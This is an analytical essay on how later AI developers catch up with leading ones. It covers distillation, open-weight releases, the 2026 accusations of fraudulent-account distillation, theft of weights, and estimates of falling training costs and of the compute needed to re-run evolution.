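A later developer can train a new model (the student) on the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). Worked solutions are much more useful for this than bare answers because they show the student the steps that led to each answer. The developer can also have the teacher invent tasks or grade the student's attempts, and use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning.

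The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report from November 2026, gives a typical example. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 training examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is being able to use the result of one expensive query repeatedly. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely too much on such distillation may end up waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

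Researchers have long disagreed about how much of a model's ability another model can gain by training on its outputs. In March 2023, a Stanford team spent less than $600 turning a small Meta model into Alpaca, which wrote much like the OpenAI model whose outputs it was trained on. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues examined such imitations in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). The imitations impressed human raters at first, but they had mostly learned the original model's style. On tasks that the training examples did not cover, they closed little or none of the gap with the original. Starting from a better base model helped more than adding examples. A base model is one that has already been trained on a very large amount of text.

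So a later developer who distils still has to supply a base model, the questions and the chips for training. The teacher model's ability also roughly limits the student's, because there is no obvious way to detect the teacher's mistakes without an independent check. Where such a check exists, as in Go, the student can surpass its teacher through practice.

### Open weights

Open weights save the later developer the whole training run. Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, which it released in July 2024. A single chip that sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 1,200 years to do the same computation. Anyone who accepted the licence could download the model for free, although running it at full precision takes about a dozen high-end chips to hold the weights.

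With the weights, a developer can retrain the model for its own purposes, remove safeguards, or build a product around it. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models, while American companies accuse Chinese rivals of copying theirs.

Weights contain what a model learned, but they don't show how to train a better one. Most companies that publish weights don't release the training data, and many leave out parts of the training method. The published model is also usually weaker than the best closed ones. To get further, a later developer has to find improvements independently or wait for the next release.

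### From o1 to R1 and s1

DeepSeek released R1, its competitor to OpenAI's o1, on 20 January 2025, four months after the o1 preview. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for o1. DeepSeek published the model's weights and much of its training method.

DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 by further training V3, a language model it already had, and this took about 5% as much computation as training V3 itself. In the version of the R1 paper published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek reported that the reasoning training took about 147,000 chip-hours and cost $294,000. V3 had taken 2.8 million chip-hours, which DeepSeek valued at $5.6 million. Neither dollar figure includes salaries, failed experiments or the purchase of the chips.

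OpenAI's proof that it could be done clearly helped DeepSeek, as did years of published research on reinforcement learning. Whether o1's outputs also helped is disputed. OpenAI said in January 2025 that DeepSeek might have used its models' outputs without permission. DeepSeek replied in the material accompanying the *Nature* paper that it had not deliberately trained V3 on text from OpenAI's models, but that the web pages in its training data contained many answers generated by those models. OpenAI also hid o1's full reasoning, so there was less to copy. DeepSeek probably worked out most of the method itself, since other researchers soon got similar training to work on a small scale by following its paper.

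After R1, the nominal price of training a reasoning model fell to about $20. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which appeared eleven days later, describes a model trained in 26 minutes on 16 chips, or about 7 chip-hours. The researchers, most of them at Stanford and the University of Washington, selected 1,000 questions from a pool of 59,000, collected worked solutions from one of Google's reasoning models, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on them. They also found that adding the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop made it reason for longer.

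After the extra training, Qwen solved 17 of the 30 AIME problems (57%), up from eight. This was better than the o1 preview, which averaged 45%, but well below the finished o1. With only 30 problems, one lucky answer raises the score by more than three percentage points.

The $20 paid for a very small part of the computation behind the finished model. Alibaba reports that it trained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. A rule of thumb of six FLOP per weight per token gives about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with 32.5 billion weights. That is more than 100,000 times the computation the s1 team used, even if its chips ran at full speed throughout. The model's ability came almost entirely from open weights and distillation, and the team's own contribution was to find out how few examples were enough.

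Other projects confirm that results depend heavily on the base model. TinyZero, by researchers at Berkeley, used R1's method to teach small Qwen models a number puzzle for under $30. A model with 3 billion weights learned to check its attempts and try again, whereas one with half a billion just guessed and stopped. In *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), rewarding a Qwen mathematics model at random raised its score on a standard test by 21 points, compared with 29 for rewarding correct answers. Random rewards did not work on models from other families. Qwen apparently had the ability already, and almost any training of this kind brought it out.

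DeepSeek's own comparison suggests that, at least for mathematics, distillation can also work better than repeating the reinforcement learning. A 32-billion-weight Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning reached 47% on the AIME mathematics exam. The same base model reached 72.6% when DeepSeek trained it on answers from R1 instead. Distillation did better here than in the 2023 study of imitations, probably because the student had long worked solutions to learn from and a stronger base.

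### The accusations of 2026

If distillation works this well, a company that publishes nothing can still lose part of its lead by selling access to its model. American companies said in 2026 that this was happening to them on a large scale.

In a letter to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 12 February, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the capabilities of American laboratories, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI said it had noticed new methods of disguising this activity to get around its defences. Yusuf Mahmood, an analyst who testified before the same committee in April, said that Google, Anthropic and xAI had made similar accusations against Chinese companies.

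Anthropic was more specific. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies went through resellers. In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, it added Alibaba, with 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. By September, the list in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) had grown to seven companies. The table gives Anthropic's own counts.

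| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | not accused | over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | not accused | over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
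| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count given |
| SenseTime | not accused | no count given; accused of buying recorded exchanges |

As evidence, Anthropic cites internet addresses, payment patterns and the data attached to requests. It says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, and that data from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. It watched MiniMax's campaign while the company was still training its model. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of its release. In September, Anthropic added that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers as training data.

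Outsiders can't check most of this, because the records are private. Anthropic also has commercial and political interests in the matter. It supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and when critics cite Chinese progress as proof that the restrictions don't work, it argues that distillation explains part of that progress. Still, the accusations include the names of companies, dates and methods of attribution, which a company would be unwise to invent. The Reuters review independently supports part of the story. Its reporters examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures and other documents, and found that the use of American models' outputs had spread from universities to industry. The documents show that distillation is common in China but don't confirm the use of fraudulent accounts.

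The accused companies said little. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* notes that none of the three named in February had replied when it went to press. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), a report on the June letter in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, says Alibaba had not answered the paper's questions. It quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who called distillation a widely used technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic accused SenseTime itself three months later. An American official told Reuters that Chinese officials also defended distillation as standard practice in July talks with the US Commerce Department, and that they said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but promised nothing concrete.

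The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much the student models learned. DeepSeek collected 150,000 exchanges, far fewer than Alibaba's 151 million but 150 times as many as the s1 team needed. Many of Alibaba's may have been repetitive or useless. Anthropic says that in its own experiments, distillation brought significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

One American official told Reuters that the US government sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms and data. Their view fits the replications better, since distillation adds skills to a base model that somebody has to build first. A distilled model may also look better than it is. In an April memo described in ASIS International's *Distillation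 AI Systems*, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that such products may appear comparable to the originals on selected benchmarks. He was complaining about unfair competition, but his warning also suggests that the copies may be weaker elsewhere.

### Staff and theft

People who change employers bring knowledge that papers and code leave out, such as which experiments failed and how to recognise trouble in a training run from experience. Bostrom counted the movement of staff and interns among the important ways ideas spread. All eight people who wrote the transformer paper eventually left Google, most of them to start or join AI companies. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and released a competitive chatbot two years after starting the company.

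Companies evidently value such knowledge. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, although Meta disputed how common such offers were. At these prices, hiring mainly spreads knowledge between rich companies. A small developer with borrowed code usually has to work without anyone who has trained a frontier model, so the careless amateur in the stepping-stone argument is less likely to get far alone.

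Theft can give a later developer things that nobody would sell. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, copied more than 1,000 confidential files to a private account while setting up a company in China, and an American jury convicted him in January 2026. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that lets thousands of them work together, so they would have been most useful to someone who could already build a large data centre. Stolen weights are useful to many more people. In early 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to its first Llama models, and within about a week somebody posted the weights on a public forum, which made them effectively open.

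Stealing a leading company's weights would give the thief a model as good as the company's own until the company trained a better one. To keep up, the thief would have to steal again or learn to train the next model, and experienced staff would help more with training than the stolen weights would.

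## How quickly does a capability become affordable to later developers?

A developer who has a good recipe but no trained weights still has to pay for a training run. The price of matching any given model falls every year, because chips get cheaper and better methods need fewer operations. Estimates of how fast it falls differ widely. If a run costs a leading company $300 million today, a later developer might get the same result for $1 million in a little over a year or in about four years, depending on the estimate.

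### Access and performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the process with two functions. Spending of i dollars buys f_h(i) operations, so f_h depends on the price of chips. A training method then turns b operations into a model with performance f_a(b). Together,

p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Performance here means something the developer can measure directly, such as how well a language model predicts the next word. Capabilities are what the model can do in practice, such as write a working program. Capabilities depend on performance, but they can appear suddenly while performance improves smoothly.

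Both functions improve over time, so a given level of performance costs less each year, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The same budget also buys better performance each year, which they call the performance effect.

A simple version of the model shows how the two effects are related. Suppose a dollar buys h operations, and better methods make each operation worth as much as a operations in some base year. Suppose also that performance grows with the logarithm of the product, which fits many measured trends fairly well:

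p = k log(a h i),

where k is a constant. To reach a fixed performance p*, a developer has to spend

i* = e^(p*/k) / (a h).

If a triples every year and h grows by 41% a year, the spending needed to reach a given performance falls by a factor of about 4.2 a year (the access effect). If spending stays the same, performance rises by k log 4.2 a year (the performance effect). This increase doesn't depend on i, so a company that spends $300 million and a group that spends $1 million improve equally fast, and the gap between them stays at k log 300.

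So the leader can stay ahead even though everything it can do now becomes affordable to others later. If a × h grows by a factor of g each year and the leader spends R times as much as a follower, the follower matches the leader's current model after

T = log R / log g

years. With a tenfold difference in spending and g = 4.2, that takes about 1.6 years, by which time the leader has a better model.

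In practice, leaders also spend more every year. Pilz and colleagues report that the compute used for the largest training runs had roughly quadrupled every year since 2010. Cheaper chips explain only part of that growth, so spending must have grown by a factor of about 2.8 a year. The two best-known cost figures are consistent with this rate, since GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020 and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. If this continued, a developer on a fixed budget would need almost 21 months to repeat each year of the leader's progress, so it would fall further behind even though its models improved every year.

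The model assumes that everyone has the same methods, which makes followers look too strong, because leading companies now keep many of their improvements secret and some design their own chips. It also assumes that developers can only use AI systems they have trained themselves. That leaves out open weights, so followers look weaker than they are.

### When being ahead doesn't help

The leader's advantage disappears if performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and a company that spends a thousand times as much on one today gains almost no accuracy. The access effect continues after the leader reaches the ceiling, so everyone else eventually reaches it too. The ceiling can also be practical, as when a voice control system needs to recognise only twenty commands and gains nothing from recognising rare words better.

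Narrow systems probably reach such ceilings more often than general ones, because a single task leaves less room for improvement. But competition can make small differences valuable even near a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of algorithmic trading, where being slightly faster than a rival can be worth a lot of money.

For dangerous capabilities, the absolute level of performance matters more than a developer's lead over others. If any model above a certain level can help its user make a biological weapon, the number of people who can train or obtain such a model only grows. The leader's better model may help with defence, for instance by finding software vulnerabilities before attackers do, but it doesn't make weaker models harmless. Pilz and colleagues doubt that defence would work as well in biology, where a cure can be much harder to find than a poison.

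Even defences that work can also be too slow. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by the AI research institute Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 report on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, which were public but had not yet reached users, into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Better closed models existed at the time, but users still had to wait for the update.

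Strong AI is also an absolute threshold. On this model, the developer with the most money crosses it first, and T is how long the next one takes to follow. Falling prices alone never put a poorer developer ahead, which is a problem for the stepping-stone argument. A poorer developer can be first only if it has a better method or the leader waits. Someone who thinks, like Yudkowsky, that the first system past the threshold may determine the outcome should therefore worry less about cheap copies and more about the leader. If progress is gradual, T is the time that leaders and governments have to prepare for less careful developers.

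But the richest developer doesn't always reach a dangerous capability first. Pilz and colleagues point out that training AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed. A narrow system for designing toxins or viruses might need similarly little compute, in which case many laboratories could afford to train one from the start.

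### How fast do training costs fall?

Pilz and colleagues use a survey of graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021, which found that the number of operations per second a dollar buys doubled about every two years. Switching to less precise numbers, which chips can multiply faster, improved this up to another tenfold, but developers can't keep reducing precision forever. With cheaper chips alone, the cost of a $300 million training run would take more than 16 years to fall to $1 million.

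Most of the decline has to come from algorithmic efficiency, which is much harder to measure. Hernandez and Brown (2020) made one of the first attempts in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They trained newer image-recognition networks to AlexNet's accuracy and counted the operations this took. The best network in 2019 needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet had in 2012, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. Later researchers extended the series to 2022 and found that the number of operations needed halved every nine months, or fell 2.5-fold a year.

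Hernandez and Brown thought the 44-fold figure might greatly understate the progress, because it counts only improvements made after AlexNet. Reaching AlexNet's accuracy with the methods of 2005 might have taken an astronomical amount of computation, and the figure leaves out the work that made that accuracy feasible.

The usual estimate for language models is that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold each year. It comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 to fit a formula relating prediction error to network size, amount of training text and date. The compute needed for a given error halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*, by one of the same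 researchers, acknowledges a serious weakness: the formula assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false and could make the estimate much too high or too low.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got about 6x a year by a different route. Most tests of AI are useful only for a year or two, because at first every model fails and then every model passes. So they put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. A model of capability C should score

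σ(α(C − D))

on a test of difficulty D, where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, and α says how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty gets half the marks.

The next step was to separate the effect of compute from that of better methods. They assumed that

C = k log F + q,

where F is training compute and q is the quality of the method, including the data. Meta had trained several sizes of each generation of its Llama models with the same recipe, so differences within a generation show the effect of compute. This gave k = 0.168. At the frontier, q went up by 0.297 a year. Keeping C fixed while q rises by 0.297 allows F to shrink by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

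The result depends heavily on k, which comes from only 12 models by one company. Using only the Llama 2 models gives 4x a year, while using only the Llama 3.1 models gives 20x. Including statistical error widens the range to 1x to 50x. Ho and colleagues don't know why the third generation of Llama models is so different.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, takes a more direct approach. For each of a dozen levels on an index that averages ten common tests, Scher looked for models that reached the level with less training compute than any before them, and drew a line through them. The compute required fell by a weighted average of about 57x a year, which the title rounds to 60x, and by a median of 16x. It fell only 2x a year at one level and 30,000x at another. Scher expected a 20x decline the following year, with an 80% chance that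 the true figure lay between 2x and 200x.

One commenter suspected that the result depended on two inefficiently trained models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which would make other models look efficient by comparison. Scher removed both and still got 44x for the average and 16x for the median, and the commenter withdrew the objection. Other problems remained, because newer models get more practice on the kinds of questions in the tests, and the questions themselves sometimes end up in the training data. But the two ended up with fairly similar estimates of how much less compute it would take to match a September 2025 DeepSeek model a year later. Scher said 20 times less, and the commenter said about 13 times less.

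### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the disagreement is noise, but the estimates also measure different things. The 3x figure covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, and its data end in 2023. Scher's data run from 2023 to 2025 and include the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot or reasoning model. Epoch AI estimates that the first reasoning models alone brought a roughly tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests. Part of this gain only shifts computation from training to use, because the models' longer answers take more computation to produce.

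Distillation probably makes an even bigger difference, because the training compute of a distilled model doesn't include its teacher's. Ho and colleagues left out models that they knew to be distilled, while Scher reasonably kept them in because he wanted to know how quickly others catch up. But a distilled copy's training compute is weak evidence of how little compute someone could have used to build the first model with the same capability.

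In Scher's own example, Alibaba's reasoning model Qwen3-30B-A3B did better than Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute, and came out seven and a half months later. At that rate, the training compute needed for a given level of performance would fall about 40-fold a year. However, Alibaba trained the small model partly on the outputs of larger Qwen3 models, whose compute is not counted in the comparison. The small model also costs more to run, according to Scher, because it uses many more tokens.

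Figures can agree by coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three well-known estimates of about 3x to 4x a year and argues that they describe three unrelated processes, one of them a fall in the cost of running models that comes mostly from distillation.

For the stepping-stone argument, catch-up rates are suited to estimating when a later developer can match an existing model. They don't apply to a developer who wants to be first to strong AI, because that developer has to build something better than any existing model and so has no model of that quality to copy.

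The table applies the rates to a training run that costs $300 million today. If each year the number of operations needed falls by a factor of r and chips improve 1.41-fold, the cost falls to $1 million after log 300 / log(1.41 r) years.

| Yearly fall in operations needed | Years until $30 million | Years until $1 million | Years until $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (cheaper chips only) | 6.6 | 16.5 | 29.7 |
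| 3x | 1.6 | 3.9 | 7.1 |
| 6x | 1.1 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| 16x | 0.7 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 60x | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

These figures cover only the final training run. They exclude the costs of salaries, failed experiments and data, which fall more slowly or not at all. The last column is much more speculative than the others because it assumes that a rate measured over a year or two continues until the cost has dropped 30,000-fold. At 60x a year, the run would soon need less computation than some student projects use, which is hard to believe for a model that now takes a data centre to train.

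The Epoch AI essay gives 10x a year as its best guess for software progress, with a range of 2x to 50x. At 10x, the $1 million run is a little over two years away. That seems a reasonable estimate of the time needed to match an existing model, but it could easily be off by a year or more in either direction.

### Gains that mostly go to the largest developers

These calculations treat a better method as equally useful to everyone, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that it isn't. To find the specific inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023, the researchers trained small language models and removed improvements one at a time to see how much computation each had saved.

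Most of the improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of two. A modern transformer with all of them needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM, the recurrent design that was standard before it. Multiplying the separate savings gives a factor of 21.7, so some of them must overlap. Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a hundredfold gain for small models, even after adding published estimates for changes they had not tested, such as better data.

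They then trained both designs at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute. To match the quality of a small LSTM, the transformer needed about 8 times less compute, and to match a better one it needed 29 times less. This happens when error falls faster with compute for one design than for the other. Suppose the avoidable error is proportional to C^(−α) for the old design and C^(−β) for the new one, with β larger than α. To match an old model trained with compute C, the new design needs an amount proportional to C^(α/β). The saving is therefore proportional to

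C^(1 − α/β).

If α/β is 0.8, a millionfold increase in compute makes the saving about 16 times as large.

The other change that helped mainly at scale was a new way to divide a compute budget between a larger network and more text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase to enlarge the network. In 2022, DeepMind showed with a model called Chinchilla that the network and the amount of text should grow equally. Following the earlier advice did little harm to a small model but wasted more and more compute as models grew.

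Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for notable models in 2023. The switch from LSTMs to early transformers then accounts for a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction for 3.7, and everything else for 2.6. Together these make a gain of about 3,360, which is much closer to 22,000 but still well short of it. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a tiny run by current standards, they think methods may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to better hardware.

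Researchers disagree about how much of this to believe. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the evidence conclusive, which seems too strong because the largest models tested had 29 million weights and the 2023 figures are extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. Few people have tried to train very large LSTMs well, so better settings might narrow the gap. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had also looked for such an effect in their historical data and found it negligible. But the newer models in those data are usually larger too, so it is hard to separate improvement over time from improvement with scale. An experiment can separate the two, so the direction of Gundlach's result is fairly credible even if the size isn't.

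If this is right, a small developer who adopts the newest published method gains less from it than a large one does. The performance gap, which stayed constant in the simple model above, then widens even if neither developer spends more.

The appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme version. Let T be training compute and A the quality of the available algorithms, and suppose capability is

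min(A, T) × T.

When A is 1,000, a developer with T = 100 has a capability of 10,000, and one with T = 10,000 has a capability of 10 million. If somebody publishes algorithms that raise A to 10,000, the large developer becomes ten times as capable, but the small one gains nothing because it already had better algorithms than it could use.

The same result casts doubt on using past rates to predict how soon followers will match today's models. Gundlach and colleagues show that the efficiency of a series of ever larger modern transformers can appear to improve by 63% a year when the baseline is LSTMs, and by 0% when it is ordinary transformers. Nobody at the frontier uses LSTMs any more, so a later developer who wants to match a frontier model can't save anything by switching away from them. To repeat the savings of the past decade, someone has to find another change as important as the transformer.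 Scher's estimate avoids this problem because it compares real models with each other.

Small developers have some grounds for optimism. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because their employers kept making the runs larger. With a different goal, they might have found savings for small budgets, as David Wu did with his Go program, KataGo.

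Data may be another exception. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares the changes in model design between GPT-2 and OLMo 2, an open model, with changes in public training data over roughly the same years. The early collection contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had liked. The later one contained useful pages that a trained classifier had picked from the whole web. Better data contributed more than better design, although Patel and Han warn against concluding that the design work was unimportant. Anyone can download these collections, and well-chosen text helps small models too.

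Scale also affects who discovers new methods. A literature review in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the most important past advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and test. A small laboratory could have had the same idea and dropped it because the idea made no difference at the scale the laboratory could afford. Later developers therefore depend more on leaders, but a published result saves them an expensive test.

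### What has happened to real models

GPT-2 provides the clearest record of falling training costs. OpenAI trained the largest version in 2019, and Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, later estimated the cost at about $43,000. In July 2024, he trained a model of the same size and similar quality for $672 with llm.c, a short training program he had written. In January 2026, he reported that his newer project, nanochat, could train a model for about $73, in three hours on eight chips, that beat GPT-2's average score on a set of 22 tests.

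That is a fall of almost 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. If chips improve 1.41-fold a year, better methods and data contributed only about 1.8-fold a year, which is lower than any of the main estimates for language models. This fits Gundlach's claim that small models have gained less. But Karpathy's two runs both used eight chips of the same type, and training time fell from 24 hours in the first to three in the second. That is a nearly fourfold improvement a year, almost all of it from software. Karpathy kept close to the old design in 2024 but was free to change it in nanochat, so some of the improvement had been available for years.

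After OpenAI published GPT-2's weights in November 2019, nobody had to pay $43,000, or even $73, to use the model. Most people get more recent capabilities the same way, by downloading a model that a company has trained. The relevant delay is therefore the time until an open model matches the best closed one.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the leading models since January. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests using the method of Ho and colleagues. Its October 2025 estimate was three months. The difference is too small to show that the gap is growing, since the date of a single release can move the average.

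The lag is surprisingly short given how much less compute the open models seem to use. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148 on the index, and GPT-5 had scored 150 less than six months earlier. Epoch AI puts Kimi's training compute at 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and GPT-5's at 6.6 × 10²⁵, although it labels the second figure speculative. If methods improved 3x a year, a developer with one-eleventh of the compute would need more than two years to catch up, and even at 60x a year it would need seven months.

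The compute figures may be wrong, or something other than ordinary progress in methods may be helping the followers. Distillation is an obvious candidate. The open models may also be slightly worse than they look. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't see, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The true lag may be closer to seven or eight months. The private tests could exaggerate it a little, because testers often run open models through outside companies that may not set them up properly.

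The lag also depends on the subject. For cyber tasks, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put it at four to seven months in July 2026. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. On a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, open models were about seven months behind.

Most of the companies that close these gaps have far more money than a university department and far less than the leaders. Pilz and colleagues call such companies secondary actors. A training run the size of Kimi K2.5's would cost roughly $10 million at the price DeepSeek gave for training V3. Individuals benefit only because these companies give the weights away, and could not easily continue if the companies stopped.

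Leading developers have meanwhile kept increasing training compute, though unevenly. Gundlach and colleagues use a growth rate of 4.1x a year for notable models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023 and xAI's Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ in July 2025, which is about fourfold growth a year. But OpenAI released GPT-5 a month after Grok 4, with perhaps an eighth of the compute, and it scored slightly higher. According to the Epoch AI essay, capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute. If so, the leaders' spending, at least on the final training run, gives them less of an advantage than the model of Pilz and colleagues would suggest. They may be spending more of their money on experiments and data.

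A later developer also has to run the model. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. The price of a given score on difficult tests has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, according to a paper by Gundlach and others that Scher cites. But these are prices for one answer at a time. A developer who wants thousands of copies of a model working on AI research around the clock needs a data centre, even if the weights are free.

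## How far can more computation replace missing ideas?

Computation can replace missing ideas if a developer has a method that improves with scale, or an automatic test of success. Without either, a developer would need more computation than anyone could buy. Scaling known methods has brought large gains, but each further step takes far more computation than the last, and researchers disagree about whether current methods can produce strong AI.

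### Re-running evolution

With enough computation, a developer could in principle re-run the natural selection that produced human intelligence. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) estimated how much that would take. They counted neurons rather than organisms, because a developer evolving an AI must run every candidate to see how well it thinks. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each has 100,000 neurons, as a fruit fly does, they have 10²⁴ in total, and other animals might raise that to 10²⁵. Simulating one neuron for one second takes about 1,000 operations with a simple model and about 10¹⁰ with a very detailed one. Models that treat groups of neurons as units might need only one or ten operations per neuron.

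Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would require between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The lower figure seems too low, because even one operation per neuron per second gives 10³⁴ with their numbers, or about 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP over the year.

Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, reached a similar total by a different method in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She assumed that the average ancestor had a nervous system like a nematode worm's, which performs about 10⁴ operations per second. With 10²¹ such animals alive at a time for 10¹⁶ seconds, evolution's total comes to about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

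Cotra's total is 200 trillion times the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of Grok 4's training run, one of the largest with a public estimate. At the price per FLOP implied by DeepSeek's figure for training V3, that much computation would cost more than a billion years of the world's economic output.

A developer could evolve intelligence far more efficiently than nature did. Much of natural selection acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as immune systems. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and selection often works against intelligence because large brains need a lot of food. Shulman and Bostrom thought that, as far as anyone knows, avoiding such waste could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. A laptop could re-run evolution if the reduction were 25 orders of magnitude, but nobody could if it were only 5. However, the developer has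 to know what to leave out, so these savings depend on the understanding that brute force was supposed to replace.

Both totals also cover only the animals' brains. *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* (2022) objects that a developer would have to simulate the environment as well, whereas evolution already had one. Shulman and Bostrom considered this problem and doubted that the best environment for evolving intelligence would closely resemble nature. A much simpler artificial world, built to reward abstract reasoning, might work better. This is plausible, but the developer would have to know which features of the world matter for general intelligence.

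### Could one Earth be enough?

These estimates assume that a second run of Earth's history would probably produce intelligence again. Human existence is poor evidence for that, because even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, anyone wondering how hard it was to evolve would live on a planet where it had. If evolution needed that much luck, a developer might have to simulate an enormous number of planets.

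Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main approaches with an example in which God tosses a coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. You are one of these people and don't know how many others there are. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were randomly selected from all the observers who exist. There would be observers either way, so heads and tails remain equally likely. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers, so tails is a hundred times as likely as heads.

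The self-indication assumption strongly favours easy evolution, because intelligence would then arise on far more planets. In the example of one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, it does so by a factor of up to 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which would overwhelm any biological evidence to the contrary. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that it may seem objectionable to draw such a strong conclusion from so little. Under the self-sampling assumption, the existence of humans provides no evidence either way, so the evidence has to come from something that observers were not guaranteed to find.

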